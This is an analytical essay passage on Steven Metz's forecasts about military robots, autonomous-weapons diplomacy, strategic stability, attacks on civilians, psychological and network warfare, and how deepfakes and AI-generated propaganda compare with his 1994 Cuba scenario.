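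Ten years later the convention's members had still not begun to negotiate a ban. They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss a possible basis for a future agreement, Travers (2026) explained in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. During the conference the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". At the midpoint Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 128 parties nevertheless failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal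 consensus*. They decide by consensus, so a large majority is not enough.

American rules allow the variation that Metz expected. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and the appropriate level may differ between a ship's missile defenses and a patrol in a city. The Nation (2024) described the United States and other powers as already working hard on combat drones that could use lethal force independently. In April 2026, however, Zagorodnyuk judged that fully autonomous weapons were still immature.

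### Whether robots make war more likely

Robots may also affect whether a government decides to fight. Metz expected a future president to find it easier to deploy a mostly robotic force and to keep it abroad for a long time. This could tempt the United States into conflicts it would otherwise avoid, draw it into quagmires and provoke terrorist attacks on Americans. Metz wrote that the country's founders had intentionally made it difficult to use force, and that robots, like airpower, would erode this "firebreak".

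Some evidence for this already existed in 2014. In *Blood and robots* (2019), Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, describes American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen as early examples of one-sided automated combat. He also observes that states wage drone war across borders without officially acknowledging a war. These campaigns show that drones can make it politically easier to use force, but not how often they do. Without drones, the United States might have launched a larger intervention with troops in some cases and done nothing in others.

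The 1995 monograph adds two dangers, though it discusses military revolutions in general, not robots. One is that the state making the breakthrough may be tempted to strike early. Metz and Kievit believed its leaders could resist the temptation, but only if they had enough self-discipline. The other is that rivals who see the breakthrough coming may attack first to prevent it, so the risk of war could begin even before the breakthrough.

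The other danger is a spiral of mutual misperception. Americans consider their intentions benign, so they overlook how threatening their power can appear. Foreign leaders may ask why the world's only superpower wants radically better forces when it faces no clear threat, and then improve their own. American leaders, knowing they meant no harm, will take this as a sign of aggression and respond in turn. The result would be an arms race in the quality of forces rather than their numbers. Metz and Kievit suggested cooperating more closely with potential allies to make the United States less intimidating, but they recognized that this would spread the technology and might help new challengers.

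Both dangers threaten strategic stability, a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. How seriously robots threaten it depends partly on how long a state's lead in robotics lasts. If commercial technology spreads as quickly as Metz expected, leads will be short. A short lead gives a leader more reason to attack at once if they think it is decisive, but less if they expect the enemy to catch up during the war.

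Metz also thought that robots could help deter aggressors and contain crises. This extends his and Kievit's 1995 argument that an aggressor can rely less on American domestic politics to prevent an intervention that puts few Americans at risk.

Gartzke argues that sending robots shows less resolve than sending soldiers, because the government risks equipment rather than lives. It may be fighting only because robots have made fighting less risky. Robots could therefore make an American threat easier to carry out but less impressive to an enemy who expects to outlast the United States. They seem most likely to deter opponents who care little about the issue in dispute.

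### Civilians as targets

Gartzke's wider argument treats war as a costly form of bargaining. Adversaries would usually both be better off agreeing in advance to the settlement a war would eventually produce. They fight partly because they disagree about who would win and how much each side is willing to suffer, and fighting gradually reveals both. A battle between robots reveals which side has the better robots, but much less about how much suffering either side would accept. Gartzke concludes that automated wars will be more frequent and less decisive.

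Gartzke also considers a weaker side fighting an army of robots. It can destroy the machines, but the enemy will replace them, and few soldiers are within reach. It must either concede or attack something else its opponent values, such as leaders, allies or civilians. Gartzke recalls that the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid got the United States to withdraw from Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans. If no Americans were on the battlefield, a leader in Aidid's position would have to look elsewhere for Americans to kill.

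The problem remains when both sides have robots. A government whose robots have lost can build more instead of surrendering. The winner then has to destroy that government's factories or threaten its people, and Gartzke expects that damage to property alone will often fail to settle a serious dispute.

This is nearly the opposite of the war between elites that Metz imagined in 2000. Metz did foresee robotic warfare leading to terrorism, but as a reaction to more frequent American interventions. Gartzke's mechanism depends on taking soldiers out of reach, so it would operate even if the number of interventions stayed the same.

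Gartzke acknowledges that war without human combatants has never occurred, so his argument rests on theory and on partial precedents such as bombing campaigns. He also accepts that some weaker states will give in, which would mean peace in those cases. Attacks on civilians may fail, too. Metz observed in 2000 that everyone who had tried sustained strategic bombing, from the Germans and the Allies in the Second World War to the Americans in Vietnam, had underestimated the enemy's willpower. But a desperate government or insurgent group may attack civilians anyway.

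Gartzke's prediction applies most directly to armies that replace their soldiers with machines. The war in Ukraine is not yet a good test of it, because drones have multiplied there without taking soldiers off the battlefield. Drones also inflict heavy casualties there, which hardly suggests a war that spares everyone except leaders. *Ghost in the Machine* describes Western militaries as moving toward such a force, with more drones and far fewer people, and warns that the United States may see its first true "spectator war" this century.

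## Information warfare and the manipulation of belief

Metz's first work on the RMA, *The Revolution in Military Affairs and Conflict Short of War* (Metz and Kievit, 1994), covered terrorism, insurgency, drug trafficking and peace enforcement, which it grouped as "conflict short of war". An army can rarely settle such conflicts by destroying targets. Metz and Kievit argued that images, beliefs and attitudes usually decide them, and that psychological technology therefore matters more than precision strikes.

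Metz and Kievit found some uses for new equipment. Raids would benefit a good deal because they are small conventional operations. Drones could scout evacuation routes, and robots could patrol a buffer zone between two armies. Investigators could trace a trafficker's deposits through the computers of an offshore bank and empty the account. But insurgents could return to handwritten messages, and they did not need to match American technology, only to inflict more losses than Congress and the public would tolerate. The United States would still depend on a local ally, and better sensors could not make a corrupt government legitimate. In a note, Metz and Kievit acknowledged a study in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, predicted that new sensors would help equally in conventional and unconventional operations.

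American values were another obstacle. An electronic locator, perhaps implanted under the skin, would help the military find citizens caught in a foreign crisis, but it could also let the government track them everywhere. Another example was an energy weapon that could bring down a suspected trafficker's plane by damaging its electronics. Such an attack would be easier to deny than a missile strike. But the traffickers would soon realize who was responsible, so the only people left to deceive would be Americans, who would regard the attack as an execution without trial. Metz and Kievit concluded that ethical and political change might have to come before a military revolution in this field.

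### A history written from 2010

Metz and Kievit explored where such a revolution might lead by inventing a history of the early twenty-first century, told in 2010 by a narrator who mostly approves of it. It begins with American failures in the 1990s. Terrorists adopt biotechnology and sabotage computer networks, peacekeeping missions turn violent, and several allied governments collapse. A small group of politicians, officers and security experts decides that the old policy of building legitimate governments abroad has failed. Their alternative, "Dynamic Defense", is to disrupt or isolate threats early without trying to resolve the underlying conflicts. They win over the president elected in 2000, who had pioneered computerized "perception-molding" in advertising.

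Two new organizations replace the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and the National Security Council. One tries to prevent conflicts through aid and diplomacy, while the other uses a mix of soldiers, police, diplomats and intelligence analysts to contain them. The reformers then convince the president and key members of Congress that traditional ethics are holding the revolution back. A sophisticated publicity campaign weakens the public's attachment to privacy and national sovereignty, which is fairly easy because a domestic war on drugs and crime has already changed attitudes. The law soon changes too, and the government stops distinguishing between foreign and domestic threats.

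The narrator's proudest example is an operation in Cuba in 2005. Fidel Castro has fallen, an elected government has failed to rebuild the country, and former members of his security forces are leading a rebellion. Washington considers the government corrupt and mainly wants to keep the war away from the United States. It secretly routes all electronic communication in and out of Cuba through a filter at Fort Meade, Maryland, where it can read and alter messages. A database sorts possible supporters of the rebellion around the world into "potential" and "active". Computerized personality simulations help planners tailor a psychological campaign to each supporter, and the active ones also receive appeals from a computer-generated rebel leader. Planners leave the real leaders free so that analysts can study their contacts, while psychotechnology turns the leaders against one another.

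Inside Cuba, all food supplies contain a long-lasting sedative, and cruise missiles spread it in areas without direct American relief. Faked broadcasts show rebel leaders as disoriented and psychotic, and Cuban television carries subliminal messages. American forces attack neutral targets, and computer-generated rebel leaders claim responsibility. The Army's "Sun Tzu Battalion," which specializes in fabricating raids, invents some of these attacks on a computer. Part of the campaign is aimed at the American public. The rebels eventually lose credibility, and the war dies down but does not end.

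The success does not last. By 2010 America's enemies have had a decade to adapt, and they concentrate on the country's intolerance of casualties, which years of low-risk operations have made worse. An attack leaves St. Louis with decades of environmental cleanup. Drugs and psychotechnology developed for foreign conflicts appear on the American black market, then in schools and workplaces. A movement called the "New Humanitarianism" questions the costs and ethics of the strategy. Members of the armed forces who no longer feel bound by the usual limits on soldiers in politics have founded their own party, the Eagle Movement. It wants a share in national policymaking, and the older parties are too intimidated to refuse.

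### What the scenario can and cannot show

Metz and Kievit wrote that their scenario was "not a prediction and certainly not a preference". They cared less about how likely it was than about the connections it revealed. The most useful of these is between deception abroad and deception at home. A secret campaign conducted through global media will also reach Americans, and a government that wants to keep it secret has a reason to mislead them. This is true even though Castro did not fall in 1995, as he does in the scenario. Metz and Kievit also warned that the country might arrive at such a policy without choosing it, through a series of small changes that each looked harmless.

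However, the scenario is fictional throughout and assumes that psychotechnology works, so it is not evidence that events would go this way. If the personality simulations were poor or Cubans recognized the broadcasts as fakes, the operation would fail, and Americans would have less reason to give up their privacy for the next one. The problems of 2010 are also fictional, so they don't prove that the strategy would backfire.

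The monograph's recommendations fit awkwardly with its story, in which sedatives were put in the food supply. Metz and Kievit concluded that success in conflict short of war "hinges on the development of psychotechnology". They wanted to find ways for "advanced artificial intelligence", among other tools, to help strategists influence opinion, mobilize public support and sometimes demobilize it. They suggested using psychotechnology first in operations such as humanitarian relief, to test whether it was politically acceptable. They may have had milder methods than sedation in mind, and they insisted on a public debate about ethics, but they did not say which kinds of manipulation to rule out.

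Metz was more definite by 2000, when he wrote *The Next Twist of the RMA*. He imagined an army faking a television broadcast of the enemy's leader surrendering, as well as "much more frightening" methods such as implants or chemicals that alter perception. He considered effective psychotechnology science fiction, but noted that space flight had been science fiction not long before. He wrote that such technologies "should be eschewed" unless the security environment changed fundamentally.

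### Attacks through computer networks

The same article considers how a country might defeat an enemy without first beating its army, by attacking its power grid, communications and banks through computer networks. In the Second World War, the Allies had to bomb almost everything because Germany and Japan had dispersed their factories. Metz thought modern economies were so interdependent that losing a few key components might bring down the whole system. An attacker could use network attacks to hinder an enemy's mobilization before a conventional campaign, or rely on them alone, most likely in a series of raids to punish or coerce.

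Metz expected such attacks to reduce the traditional advantage of large, rich states. Industrial war favored states because few other organizations could pay for the troops, equipment and supplies. A network attack might require only a few computers, an internet connection and skills people already learn in civilian life. Private groups might match national armed forces, or fight "gang wars" with one another on servers around the world. The victim might suffer a long series of breakdowns before realizing it was under attack. Even then, officials might have to tell the president that the country was at war with an enemy they could not identify. Retaliation would be difficult. Deterrence would be too, because an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear a response.

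Metz was much less sure that network attacks could win a war. He wrote in 2000 that the technology for a strategic campaign did not yet exist, and that the failure of banks and transportation might strengthen a population's will instead of breaking it. He also described information warfare as less lethal than conventional force but less precise. Press reports disagreed about whether the United States had attacked Serbian networks in 1999. Some said it had held back, partly because nobody could predict how far the damage would spread and because commanders might face war crimes charges. Yet in January 2000 the head of US Space Command announced that his organization had received the mission of "computer attack". Metz thought states and other groups would probably keep trying the method until someone proved it ineffective, because it looked less risky than other kinds of fighting.

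### Propaganda on the internet

Metz's later work makes the tight control in the Cuban scenario seem less plausible. In *The Internet, New Media, and the Evolution of Insurgency*, Metz (2012) argued that the internet was changing how people decide what to believe. They used to trust information because it came from family, their community or an institution with authority. Online they often cannot trace a claim to its source, so they tend to accept whatever supports their existing beliefs. This helps insurgents in places where people already think badly of the state.

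It also makes the effect of a message hard to predict. Metz expected insurgents to put out many stories, even contradictory ones, and to amplify any that seemed to work. A government could copy this trial and error, but it could not design a campaign in advance and count on the result, as the planners in the Cuban scenario do. A distrusted government would have a further handicap, because people would be inclined to disbelieve even its accurate statements.

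Three years later, in *Countering the Islamic State in the Asymmetric Social Media Battlefield*, Metz (2015) wrote that the United States was losing the online contest with the Islamic State. By one estimate the group had about 46,000 Twitter accounts, and it could open new ones as fast as others closed the old ones. Its promise of heroism appealed to alienated young people more than American messages about moderation and safety did. Richard Stengel, an undersecretary of state, had proposed a coalition communications hub to issue daily guidance on themes. Metz called the thinking behind this "simply wrong", because the Islamic State owed its success to a powerful story and the ability to spread it quickly, with few organizational or ethical limits. Better coordination would not give the coalition either advantage.

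Metz thought Washington could either concentrate on the physical war and hope that defeat would discredit the Islamic State, or support unofficial "social media guerrillas", much as eighteenth-century governments licensed privateers to attack enemy ships. No government would control these volunteers, and they might be as lawless as the group itself. He thought the risk was probably too great at the time, but that desperation might lead policymakers to consider it. The 1994 scenario also begins with defeats that persuade American leaders to abandon their restraints. Despite its skill at propaganda, the Islamic State was defeated militarily and lost the last of its territory in Syria in 2019.

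Few publicly available sources cover Metz's views on disinformation after that, and they do not show what he thinks of propaganda made with AI. *Social Media Has Democratized Psychological Warfare. Can the U.S. Military Adapt?*, published by World Politics Review in November 2018 or later, continues the theme of the 2015 column. It argues that anyone with a cell phone and the right skills can reach more people than an old-fashioned psychological operations team. Metz's authorship of the article is unconfirmed.

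### How much of the scenario exists now

In March 2022, a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a video appeared to show President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, almost exactly the faked broadcast Metz had described in 2000. Brookings (2023) called it the first high-profile use of a deepfake, a realistic forgery made with AI, during an armed conflict. Governments have also used deepfakes outside war. Issues in Science and Technology's *“Increasingly Convincing” Deepfakes Raise Concerns* (2023) cites a New York Times report on the first deepfake videos that a foreign government had used to undercut the United States.

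Faking a raid is also feasible. An AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused confused news reports and, according to the Irregular Warfare Center (2023), a Defense Department research center, economic harm. The center then wrote that AI could create the illusion of an attack, a war or a resistance movement. An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, urges American forces to use deepfakes themselves, for instance to spread insecurity within an enemy unit. The culture magazine Dazed reports that US Special Operations Command is also interested in deepfakes. It cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon reviewed its clandestine information warfare in 2022, after Twitter and Facebook removed fake accounts that the Pentagon had allegedly run. The idea of a Sun Tzu Battalion has supporters inside the military, although none of this amounts to one.

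The evidence that such methods change the course of a conflict is much weaker. Zelenskyy's office disowned the fake video immediately, and Brookings notes that it had warned of this kind of forgery before the war. Ukraine kept fighting. Russia did not control Ukraine's communications, so it could not suppress the denial. A better fake might do more damage if the real leader could not answer it. The filter at Fort Meade may therefore be the most important device in the Cuban scenario, because planners who control a country's communications can suppress the denial as well as broadcast the lie.

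The personality simulations are harder to judge. Language models can cheaply write a different message for every person on a list, but the scenario also depends on planners being able to predict how each person will react. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) describes the relationship between people's attitudes and the media they consume, including foreign propaganda, as murky at best, despite technologies claimed to decode or manipulate it. Even a chatbot that reliably changed people's survey answers would fall far short of the scenario's psychotechnology, which turns rebel leaders in Cuba against comrades they know personally.

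Western military thinking has nevertheless moved toward the 1994 view of what decides conflicts. Girodano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, welcomed a report by NATO's chief scientist and wrote that the decisive terrain is often how people perceive, interpret, decide and act. Governments that accept this have a reason to defend their own citizens' minds as well as to influence other people's. In the scenario, the US government treats foreign manipulation of American psychology as a security threat while manipulating Americans itself. *From Panic to Policy* warns of a less dramatic version of this problem, in which policymakers who overestimate foreign propaganda may restrict free expression and neglect the domestic reasons people lose confidence in democratic institutions.
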